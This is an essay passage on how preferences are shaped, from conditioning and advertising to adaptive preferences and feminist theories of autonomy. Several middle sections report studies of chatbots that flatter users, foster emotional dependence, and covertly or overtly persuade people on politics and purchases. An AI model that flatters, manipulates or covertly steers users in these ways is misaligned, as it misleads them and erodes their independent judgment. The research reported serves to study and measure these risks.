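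Evaluative conditioning changes how much people like something by showing it together with things they already like or dislike. In a 2001 experiment by Michael Olson and Russell Fazio, people watched a stream of pictures, looking for a particular target. Among the other pictures, one Pokémon character repeatedly appeared with pleasant words and images, and another with unpleasant ones. People later preferred the first character, apparently without having noticed the pairings. *Evaluative Conditioning in Humans*, a 2010 meta-analysis by Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues, found an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations across 214 studies. The effect was larger in people who had noticed the pairings, and smaller when the pleasant or unpleasant images were shown too briefly to see.

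Tal Moran and colleagues repeated Olson and Fazio's experiment with 1,478 people in 2021. They still found a small effect after using the original test to exclude people who had noticed the pairings, but the effect disappeared when they used three other tests. Conditioning that people don't notice may therefore be very weak, or may not happen at all with this method. But someone who notices that a Pokémon keeps appearing beside puppies may not notice that this is making her like it, so being aware of the pairing doesn't guarantee that she could resist its effect.

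Published averages like Hofmann's may also be too high, because journals prefer striking results. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) notes that some researchers found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for this bias.

### Choosing, and seeming to have chosen

People also change their own preferences by choosing. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked 225 women to rate household appliances, then let each choose one of two to keep. When the women rated the appliances again, they scored the one they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower. For decades, psychologists took this as evidence that choosing something makes people like it more.

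M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the same pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. A rating *r* is a person's real liking *u* plus some random error *e*:

*r* = *u* + *e*

Suppose a woman gives a toaster and a coffee maker the same rating but really likes the toaster a little more. She will probably choose the toaster. Her second ratings will contain new random errors, so on average they will reflect the difference that the first ratings missed. The ratings move apart because her choice reflected what she already liked. Chen and Risen confirmed this by having some people rate everything twice *before* choosing. These people's ratings also moved apart in favor of the item they later chose, which the choice can't have caused.

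The criticism was correct, but choice itself does seem to have some effect on preferences. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies whose designs avoid the problem and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Tali Sharot and colleagues reported in 2012 that hypothetical choices between holiday destinations still affected people's ratings two and a half to three years later, but only when people had made the choices themselves. According to *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), these changes happen most often when the original preference is weak or uncertain. A woman who likes Greece and Thailand about equally may come to prefer the one she picks, but choosing a holiday she dreaded probably wouldn't make her enjoy it.

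In experiments on choice blindness, people defend choices they never made. Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than 26% of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they readily explained the choice, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. In a later study, people who had mistakenly defended a face became more likely to pick it when they chose between the same two faces again.

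Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) did the same with political opinions, secretly changing some of people's survey answers. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, participants who didn't correct the altered answers moved towards them. The shift was still there a week later, and it was larger when they had come up with arguments for the position.

These results are awkward for Frankfurt's view that people make a desire their own by identifying with it. The participants identified with choices that someone else had made for them, and gave reasons they took to be their own. But the experimenters mostly swapped choices that participants cared little about or had only just made. Nobody has shown that people will keep defending a swapped choice about something as important and settled as whom they married.

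### Advertising

Like the demons in Galbraith's example, advertisers try to give people new desires. They spend enormous sums on this, so their results are a good test of what deliberate influence can do on a large scale.

In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 American campaign advertisements on 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential election. On average, an advertisement changed how favourably people saw a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effects were similarly small for Democrats and Republicans, and for attacks and praise, so the small average did not result from large effects cancelling out.

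Commercial advertising does not seem much more powerful. Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman (2021) estimated the effect of television advertising on sales of 288 brands in American shops. For a typical brand, doubling the advertising raised sales by roughly 1%. Sales can also rise without any change in preferences, since an advertisement may remind someone to buy a soup they already liked.

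Some brand tastes, however, are very durable. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (2012), Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow studied Americans who had moved to a state where different brands were popular. About 60% of the gap between their purchases and their new neighbours' disappeared soon after the move, presumably because the local shops had different stock, prices and promotions. The rest took around two decades to halve. The movers could buy the same things as their neighbours but kept choosing what they were used to, which is much better evidence of a preference than a week's sales. Advertising was only part of the cause, along with years of eating the product. Living among certain goods for years seems to affect what people want far more than any single message about them.

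### Chatbots and political opinions

A chatbot can answer objections, which no television advertisement can do, but early work tested a simpler kind of influence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and its suggestions affected both what they wrote and the opinions they reported straight afterwards.

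In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations took nine minutes on average. When the researchers simply told a model to be as persuasive as it could, people moved about 8 points towards its position on a 100-point scale. They moved almost 11 points when the model concentrated on facts and evidence. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point. One month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the original change.

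By 2026, AI systems were better than expert humans at changing people's attitudes in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched them against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had three weeks' notice of the task, but the AI changed people's attitudes by 4.6 points more than they did. Its advantage seemed to come from the amount of information it supplied, about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human typing speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

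This kind of persuasion differs from conditioning because it gives people reasons, or at least statements that look like reasons. It may overload their judgment rather than bypass it as a brainwasher would, since few people can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

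A chatbot can also change what people do without changing what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults talked to an AI about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The approaches that changed attitudes most were different from those that produced the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue, for example, was among the best ways of changing attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. Attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had, so in many cases the AI was getting people to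 act on a preference they already held.

The same applies to donations. In another of the tests against human experts, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI about donating gave 21 pence more than those who had discussed a neutral topic. About four and a half months later, the conversation had no detectable effect on a new decision about whether to donate. Presumably, many of these people already cared about children, and the AI temporarily made that concern more pressing.

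*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports even larger effects on a choice that mattered less. Among 2,012 participants, the share who chose a sponsored book ranged from 22% to 61%, depending on how the researchers promoted it. Random picking would have given 20%. Most people have no settled preference among five unfamiliar books, so a chatbot may steer the choice without overcoming an existing preference.

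### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fit naturally into the conversation. For example, it might mention the policy to someone asking about jobs or savings.

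Eight weeks of the hidden campaign moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation, given to another group at the end, moved them by 0.36. If the survey had been a referendum, the hidden campaign would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The hidden campaign had little effect, partly because 40% of the people it targeted never came across the subject. But even among those who did hear the arguments, the effect was only about 0.07. People whose conversations gave the chatbot more openings heard more arguments but didn't change their minds any further, and the effect didn't grow from week to week. The targeted users were also slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

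This is the best evidence so far against the idea that a chatbot can gradually remake people's opinions without their noticing. It isn't conclusive, because the chatbot was instructed to be restrained, the participants knew they were in a study, and a company could train a model for persuasion instead of only instructing it. In a side test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it, much as Jakesch's writing assistant had. Their attitudes changed by 0.17 standard deviations, and three weeks later the change from their original attitudes was 0.10.

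### Flattery and judgment

Chatbots often agree with people too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. They also had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. On seven-point scales, the flattered group rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Another 804 people, who read about invented quarrels, reacted the same way but more strongly.

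Cheng and colleagues questioned participants immediately after they saw the chatbot's responses, so they measured judgments and intentions, not whether anyone apologised. They also compared a flattering chatbot with one designed to avoid flattery, so their results can't show whether a flattering chatbot is worse than no chatbot.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included people who used no AI. Its 1,500 participants each faced ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and first said which way they were leaning. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have been without it. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the two groups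 to move apart. Making the chatbot more flattering reduced this effect but didn't drive people further apart than having no chatbot.

The two results are compatible. An investor can learn something useful from a flattering chatbot that also has information about shares. But when a man describes a quarrel with his sister, the chatbot has only his side of the story, so it has little basis for correcting him.

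### Coming to want the chatbot

Studies of repeated use come closer to measuring a new want. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Participants generally preferred to discuss such matters with friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with a flattering chatbot than among those with a neutral one. The flattered group were also a little less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent as much time with other people as before.

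Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for a pattern familiar from addiction, in which people want something more while liking it less. They adjusted a language model's internal workings to make it friendlier or more distant, and 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. People at first found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the difference was 4 points. People also became sadder about parting from the chatbot, especially a friendly one. After the month, those with friendly versions scored almost 6 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future. A separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once showed no such effect a month later.

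In a study by Kirk and colleagues, about 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one more person developed this pattern for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a distant one. Four weeks with a friendly chatbot had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health, so the increased wanting didn't seem to come from any lasting benefit.

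This is the strongest evidence that an AI system has created a want and not just an opinion. The chatbot's friendliness made people want companionship more than they otherwise would have, but only after repeated use. However, the researchers relied mainly on what people said they intended to do. They also gave people the chance to spend time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and on average the friendly versions didn't make people more likely to take it. Nobody checked whether the wish for companionship lasted through a few months without the chatbot.

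Other trials have had less clear results. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, gave 992 people five days of advice from a chatbot and found that personalising it affected how they sought advice and shared information. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the type of chatbot made no significant difference. The people who chose to use it most were lonelier and more dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

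### Real conversations and real feeds

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has looked for harm to users' autonomy in ordinary conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for users forming false beliefs, making value judgments that weren't really theirs, and acting against their own values. They mostly measured the *potential* for these harms, as when a user repeatedly asks whether she is a good person and accepts the answer.

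Each kind of severe potential occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind. Signs that people had acted on false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values appeared in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them to a partner or relative and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

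The researchers found no case in which Claude had distorted someone's value judgments, which is the kind of harm closest to an engineered preference. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the method could detect such a change only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. It would miss a case like Sweet Sally's, since she was content with her new values and would never have complained about them. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with more potential for harm got higher ratings than average.

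Recommendation feeds can influence people without a conversation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of the social network X to a chronological feed or an algorithmic one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, and they began to follow more conservative activists. People who switched the other way hardly changed, and Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect on party support in either group.

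This may explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found little effect from turning the algorithm off. According to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, those experiments couldn't show whether the algorithm had already influenced people before they began. But an effect that outlasts the algorithm doesn't necessarily mean that people's values have changed. Someone who has followed twenty activists will keep seeing their posts in a chronological feed until she unfollows them.

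*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a similar problem on another platform. A temporary campaign to promote socially useful content led people to use the platform more, even after the campaign ended. This was partly because the algorithm had learned from their behaviour during the campaign and changed what it showed them. Anyone who looked only at their behaviour could mistake the effect of the changed feed for a change in their preferences.

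### What would settle the question

No experiment has produced anything like Beth's new devotion to philosophy, let alone Sally's new character. The large effects are mostly on opinions about policies, small actions, or choices between things people hardly care about, and many fade within months. This is evidence against the fear that a chatbot could replace an adult's values in an afternoon.

The experimental evidence is less reassuring about slow changes. Most of these experiments lasted between ten minutes and eight weeks, whereas the most durable tastes, such as those of the Americans who moved house, took years to form. Experiments on adults also provide little evidence about children, who have fewer settled preferences to resist with. And a small average can hide a large effect on a few people, which matters when more than a billion people use AI.

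A decisive study would randomly assign people to assistants that differ in only one respect, such as how much they flatter, and follow them for at least a year. It would measure preferences through choices with real consequences, such as how to spend a free Saturday, whether to take a problem to a friend or to the assistant, and how much money to accept for giving up the assistant for a month. The researchers would then move everyone to the same neutral assistant and the same feed for several months before offering the choices again, so that a difference between the groups couldn't come from what they were currently seeing.

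The researchers would also need to correct any false beliefs the assistants had encouraged. If a woman stops preferring the assistant's advice once she learns that it agrees with everybody, she mainly had a mistaken belief about its quality. If she still prefers it, the researchers could tell her how it had been set up and ask whether she wanted to keep the preference, which is roughly Christman's test. Her answer wouldn't be decisive, since implanted values can lead a person to endorse those same values. The researchers should therefore find out whether she can still respond to a good reason to change, for instance by seeing whom she asks after the assistant has recently given her bad advice and her sister good advice.

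Such a study would need about 5,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one from hidden persuasion. That assumes measurements as precise as those in the main comparison by Velez and colleagues, which included 2,566 people. Researchers would also need participants' consent, and people who have agreed to let researchers try to change what they want may be more guarded than ordinary users.

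## Preferences adapted to a lack of options

People's surroundings can change what they want even when nobody is trying to influence them. Philosophers worry especially about people who want little because they have never been able to get much.

### The fox and the grapes

In an old fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster used the term "adaptive" for preferences like the fox's, which people have only because another option is out of reach. Elster saw a problem here for utilitarians who measure welfare by whether people get what they want. They have to say that keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't make him worse off, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so his preference can hardly justify keeping them from him.

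The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum found similar problems in what deprived people say about their own lives. Sen discussed a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows were among the most deprived in the region. Nussbaum wrote about poor working women in India who stayed with violent husbands. One of them, Vasanti, thought her husband's violence was bad but saw it as part of "women's lot in life", according to Nussbaum's account, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

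Neither case is quite like the fox's. The widows may never have known good health, so they may not have given up an earlier hope of it. Vasanti had come to regard the beatings as something a wife puts up with, but she hadn't persuaded herself that they were harmless. Both cases are still difficult for any theory that measures well-being by reported satisfaction. For example, a health service that set its budget by the number of complaints would spend more on the widowers than on the widows.

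Consent raises the same difficulty. In *On Liberty*, Mill condemned polygamy among the Mormons but opposed suppressing it by force, partly because the women entered these marriages voluntarily. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, objects that the women's voluntary entry can't settle the matter unless we also know how their circumstances had shaped what they wanted. Mill himself remarked that the customs of the world taught women to think marriage "the one thing needful", but he didn't conclude that their consent counted for any less.

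### Making the best of it

A person can settle for less without having an adaptive preference. Enoch describes a teenager who would most like to be a great composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She realises she lacks the talent for composing, so she studies philosophy. She always preferred philosophy to law, so that preference hasn't adapted to anything. She has an adaptive preference only if she comes to prefer philosophy to composing, so that she would now choose philosophy even if she had the talent to compose. The change also can't come from learning something new about a composer's life, such as how hard it is on families.

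A woman who becomes a man's third wife may likewise prefer that marriage to staying single in her community, but prefer a monogamous marriage to both. In that case her preferences haven't adapted to her options, though those options are bad. She has consented to being a third wife rather than staying single, but not to having only those two options, so her consent doesn't excuse whoever took the others away.

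Enoch thinks that truly adaptive preferences are usually irrational in one respect. If someone offered you money to want a saucer of mud, you would have a reason to have the desire, but the mud would be no more desirable. Similarly, the teenager will be happier if she prefers philosophy to music, but that doesn't make philosophy the better career. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the preference isn't hers. Adapting may be very good for her, and for people in much worse situations it can be a way to survive.

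### Character planning

People sometimes adapt their preferences on purpose. A woman who knows she will never be able to afford foreign travel might set out to enjoy walking near her home by learning the names of the birds and joining a rambling club. Elster called this character planning and thought it was compatible with autonomy, or at least not bad for the reasons that adaptive preferences are. He distinguished character planning from adaptive preference formation in three ways, and Colburn (2011) argues in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that none of them works.

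- **Causes and conscious strategies.** Elster described the fox's change of mind as purely causal, whereas people engineer their own characters by conscious strategies. Colburn replies that character planning has causes too. The walker's decision to join the club is as much a part of the causal order as the fox's disappointment.
- **Unconscious and conscious change.** Elster said that adaptation happens behind a person's back. But hardly anyone consciously decides to become hungry or sleepy, and it would be absurd to conclude that eating and sleeping threaten autonomy.
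- **Drives and meta-preferences.** Elster also said that drives shape adaptive preferences, while preferences about one's own preferences guide character planning. Colburn answers with Friedman's obedient wife, whose wish to be obedient could make her suppress her dislike of washing up without noticing. This would count as character planning, even if she wished to be obedient only because her society had no place for independent women. Conversely, someone who is always hungry might deliberately cultivate a taste for cheap food so that she can eat more. A drive is behind the change, but it looks like planning.

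Colburn thinks Elster needed a clearer idea of autonomy. On Colburn's view, people are autonomous when they decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly. They needn't have reflected on their values, but they must be disposed to endorse them on reflection, and nothing must undermine the independence of that reflection. Covert influence undermines this independence. An influence is covert if it explains a person's preference only as long as the person doesn't know about it.

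Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes pictures of ice cream on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. People in the audience then want ice cream and think they want it because it is delicious. If someone told them about the pictures, they might reject the desire or find some other reason to keep it. Either way, the pictures would no longer be the whole explanation. Similarly, the fox couldn't go on believing that the grapes are sour if he knew he believed it only because he couldn't reach them. The walker, by contrast, can fully explain how she came to love local birds without loving them any less.

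This is a better distinction than Elster's, but it doesn't handle deliberate resignation well. The slave might consciously give up wanting to leave the estate in order to get through the day, with nothing about the process hidden from him. Colburn says that character planning supports autonomy only if people would, on reflection, approve of the character they are aiming for, but the slave might well approve of being calm.

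Some conditioning also works on people who know all about it. In *Brave New World*, the Director explains the hatchery's methods to students, who keep their own conditioned tastes. Colburn can accept this, since he says only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence. But he then needs another way to explain what is wrong with the students' tastes.

### Hunger, ageing and disability

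Colburn's test gives the sensible result that ordinary hunger is not a product of covert influence. A man may not know which hormones make him want his lunch, but he will still want it after a doctor has explained them. A woman who has had too little food for years is a harder case. She may say that she has never been a big eater. If this is true only because her appetite has adapted to scarcity, and she would begin to want more once she realised it, the influence is covert.

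As people age, several processes can produce the same preference. Suppose a woman who used to dance until dawn prefers an early night at sixty-five. She may simply have lost the taste for dancing, much as Enoch says he lost his for quinoa salad, or she may still love it but find it hurts her knees. She isn't like the fox in either case. But if she feels unwelcome in clubs and has therefore persuaded herself that they were always boring, she is deceiving herself as the fox did, and the influence is covert. Someone who knew only how she spent her Saturday nights couldn't tell which had happened.

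Mistakes about adaptation may do the most harm in cases of disability, because it is easy to dismiss a disabled person's contentment as sour grapes. Enoch cites evidence from the philosopher Peter Railton about people with colostomies, who pass waste through an opening in the abdomen into a bag. People with permanent colostomies are happier than they had expected to be, and happier than patients with temporary ones, but they would still prefer to live without a colostomy. Their moods seem to have adapted without changing that preference, so contentment alone is poor evidence of an adaptive preference.

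Other people's preferences do change. Imagine a runner who loses the use of her legs, takes up wheelchair basketball and later says that she wouldn't swap her present life for her old one. She knows that the accident led her to the sport, but she can also explain what she likes about it, and unlike most people who doubt her, she has tried both lives. By Colburn's test, her preference is independent. There would be more reason to doubt her if she insisted that she had never enjoyed running, although she had often written in her diaries about enjoying it.

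### A defence of adaptive preferences

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many of the preferences philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing (*In defense of adaptive preferences*, 2009). He distinguishes the good ones from the bad ones by the person's own appraisal of them. He later added that people should consider how they came to have a preference as well as what it is for.

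In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) also argues that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with covertly caused preferences. He suspects that Colburn has confused causes with justifications. Someone who explains why she wants ice cream usually says what is good about it, not how her desire arose. "It's delicious" can be an excellent reason to eat ice cream even if a hidden picture made her think of it. Bruckner adds that what first caused a preference may not be what sustains it now. He notes that Colburn seems sympathetic to adding a repudiation condition, under which a covertly caused preference would presumably be defective only if the person would reject it on learning its cause.

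This is a good defence of the filmgoer, and of most people who have accepted a disappointment. It is weaker when circumstances have shaped a person's appraisals along with her preferences. A woman who has learned all her life that her comfort matters less than her husband's may approve of wanting little, just as Sweet Sally would approve of her implanted values.

### Norms that everyone can see

As Veltman and Piper (2014) point out in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender*, oppression can deform people's desires as well as limit their options. Enoch gives the example of a young woman in a conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can have more food than they need. Nobody has to deceive her. She may know that she does this because her mother taught her to and all the other women do it, and she may wholeheartedly approve, so she seems to pass both Frankfurt's test and Colburn's.

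Many feminist philosophers still doubt that she is autonomous. Natalie Stoljar calls the idea that preferences based on oppressive norms can't be autonomous "the feminist intuition". It has encouraged relational accounts of autonomy, which emphasise people's dependence on others. On some of these accounts, people need good relationships only to develop the skills for governing themselves, while on others certain social conditions are part of what autonomy is.

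Marina Oshana defends an account of the second kind, on which autonomous people must actually have power over the important parts of their lives. One of her examples is a woman under the Taliban who can't earn a living, travel without a male relative or decide how long her daughters go to school. Oshana holds that this woman isn't autonomous even if she endorses these restrictions. On her view, the Deferential Wife also lacks autonomy, because of her subservience itself rather than her desire for it.

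This explains what is wrong with the women's situations but little about their preferences. Oshana holds that a newly released prisoner can be autonomous even if he longs to go back to prison. It seems to follow that the hungry woman could become autonomous as soon as her society gave her equal power, even if she kept starving herself out of habits it had taught her. The workers in Huxley's hatchery, if they were competent enough, would likewise be autonomous once the Directors were dead.

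Paul Benson argues that people can lose autonomy because of how they regard themselves. He describes an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her passions as symptoms of mental instability. She trusts him and the medical science of the day, so she concludes that she is incompetent. She can still reason, but Benson thinks she has lost autonomy because she no longer considers herself fit to answer for her actions.

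That is plausible about her, but oppressive norms don't always destroy people's confidence. Benson also discusses a successful eighteen-year-old student who feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and spends a lot of time and money trying to acquire it. Stoljar points out that the student may feel competent to defend her conduct by the standards of the fashion industry. The hungry woman may be equally sure that she is a good wife. Requiring self-respect for autonomy therefore doesn't exclude some of the people who have absorbed these norms most completely.

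### The content-neutral reply

Defenders of content-neutral theories think that a person can autonomously choose a subordinate life. Marilyn Friedman says this even of some women who stay with violent husbands, if they have reflected on staying and care most deeply about their religious or moral beliefs about marriage. Friedman considers them less autonomous than women who reject norms of subordination, but still autonomous. Andrea Westlund imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate role. Only one is willing to listen to critics and answer them, even though they don't convince her. Westlund thinks only this woman governs herself.

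The philosopher Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live in relative seclusion and wear veils in public. They say openly that seclusion limits their education and movement, but they also value the modesty and social standing that come with it. They seem to understand their own situation. Christman objects that Oshana's theory makes an egalitarian society a condition of personal autonomy, so nobody could autonomously prefer any other kind of society. Diana Meyers adds that some people thrive on resisting oppressive norms, and it would be strange to say that the oppression they are fighting makes them non-autonomous.

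These replies show that a subordinate position doesn't always make a person's preferences less her own, but the hungry woman's preferences may still not be her own, because she may never have had a chance to consider anything else. Catriona Mackenzie suggests that the rival theories describe different parts of autonomy: having opportunities, having the skills to use them, and regarding oneself as entitled to decide. On this view, a Pirzadi woman might have the skills and self-respect but lack many of the opportunities.

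### Khader's warning

Serene Khader worries that outsiders are too quick to find a defect in oppressed people. She rejects Elster's view that adaptive preferences are irrational or unconscious. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she defines them as preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people form in conditions that don't help them flourish, and that they might change after examining them and experiencing better conditions. On this definition, the problem with adaptive preferences is their effect on people's lives, not a lack of autonomy.

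Khader describes three mistakes that aid workers and other outsiders make:

- They assume that a choice between bad options reveals what a person most wants.
- They overlook the trade-offs that other people have forced on her. A woman who has unprotected sex with her husband despite the danger of HIV may care about her health, but also need his income and fear what he will do if she refuses.
- They mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

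In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Khader gives examples of the stories that result. One is that teenage girls in sub-Saharan Africa have trouble finishing school because they can't make decisions about their own lives. But a girl whose family can't pay for her books may be excellent at making decisions and still have to leave. Khader (2020) makes a related criticism of theories like Oshana's, which treat the need to resist or negotiate as evidence that a person's autonomy is compromised.

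Cudd finds the three mistakes illuminating but thinks Khader draws the wrong conclusion from them. Telling women to abandon their culture's values may be disrespectful or counterproductive, but Cudd seems right that this doesn't show they hold those values autonomously. Khader's warning is most useful as advice about evidence, because it lists several things that can look like an adapted preference to someone who hasn't asked the women.

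### Enoch's argument from injustice

Enoch agrees that many apparent cases aren't real ones, and asks what to say about those that are. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Consent matters mainly because it makes people the authors of their own lives.
2. Two distinct values are involved in this. People have *sovereignty* over something if they have the last word on it. They have *nonalienation* if their own deep commitments determine what happens.
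3. If injustice towards a person has shaped her preference in the right way, acting on it doesn't give her nonalienation, even if she endorses it.
4. So when she consents because of such a preference, an important part of what normally gives consent its force is weak or missing.
5. So her consent carries less moral weight than it otherwise would.

The two values in the second premise usually go together, but an act can serve one at the expense of the other. If a man is determined to give up gambling and his wife secretly blocks his bank card on a night when he is tempted, his life fits his commitments better than it otherwise would have, but she has taken the decision away from him.

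The third premise is the most controversial. Enoch supports it by imagining another woman who eats too little so that her husband can have more. Nobody else in her society does this or expects it, and she does it out of love. Enoch sees no failure of autonomy here, although both women have the same preference and endorse it. He concludes that the difference lies in how they came to have it. Someone could also use unjust means to give a person *good* preferences, as the state tried to do with Alex in *A Clockwork Orange*, so the content of a preference can't be decisive.

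Injustice doesn't taint every preference it causes. Suppose a kidnapper locks a man in a room for years with little in it but a piano, and he comes to love playing. The kidnapping caused this preference, but Enoch thinks the injustice of it is irrelevant and the preference is the man's own. Enoch admits he can't state exactly when injustice has shaped a preference in a way that undermines autonomy. He says autonomy comes in degrees, depending on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played. People can also make a tainted preference their own, perhaps by endorsing it once they understand where it came from.

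Not everyone will accept that injustice is what matters. Imagine two villages whose people have come to want only one meal a day, one because of a drought and the other because a landlord steals the harvest. If both are content with this, Enoch's argument implies that only the second village's preference is flawed, although the same psychological process may have produced both. He could answer, as in the case of Diana and Ernie, that self-government contrasts with government by other people. Enoch compares the victim of injustice to a pawn in someone else's game. The comparison fits the landlord's victims well, but it fits the hungry woman less well because perhaps nobody planned the custom that makes her eat last.

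In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the Blog of the APA, Richard Pettigrew argues that whether injustice undermines consent depends on how it shaped the preference behind it. In one of his examples, people put others first because their families punished them whenever they sought anything for themselves. If one of them offers you an ornament, Pettigrew thinks it is somewhat wrong to take it. In another, Holt has a child only because of persistent pressure from a partner and an unjust society. Caring for the child then changes how Holt sees things, and a game that once seemed dull and repetitive becomes a way of growing close. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew considers that consent fully effective, because Holt's new preferences came from paying attention to what parenthood is like.

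Pettigrew's account would also explain why the captive's love of the piano is his own. But paying attention doesn't guarantee independence. The hungry woman watches her sons eat every day and may have learned to take real pleasure in it, without ever having had the chance to find out what eating enough is like.

### Why Enoch does not conclude that others may step in

Enoch calls his own conclusion dangerous. The rulers Berlin warned about might welcome an argument that some people's consent counts for less. But the argument only weakens one reason for leaving people alone. It isn't a reason to interfere with them, and Enoch thinks several other reasons not to interfere remain.

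A woman who becomes a third wife may simply have taken the best option she had. If so, she is worse off if the state forbids the marriage and changes nothing else. Officials would find it very hard to tell whether her preference is adaptive, and the questions they would have to ask might themselves be outrageous. Even when they are right about her, prosecuting her husband may do more harm than good.

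She also keeps her sovereignty. Whatever shaped her preference, it is still her marriage, and anyone who overrules her takes away her final say over it. Enoch leaves open how much sovereignty weighs against other values, but he thinks it is especially important in politics. He also doesn't think his argument insults her, because it implies nothing about whether she is a full agent or responsible for what she does, and he places the fault with the people and institutions that wronged her.

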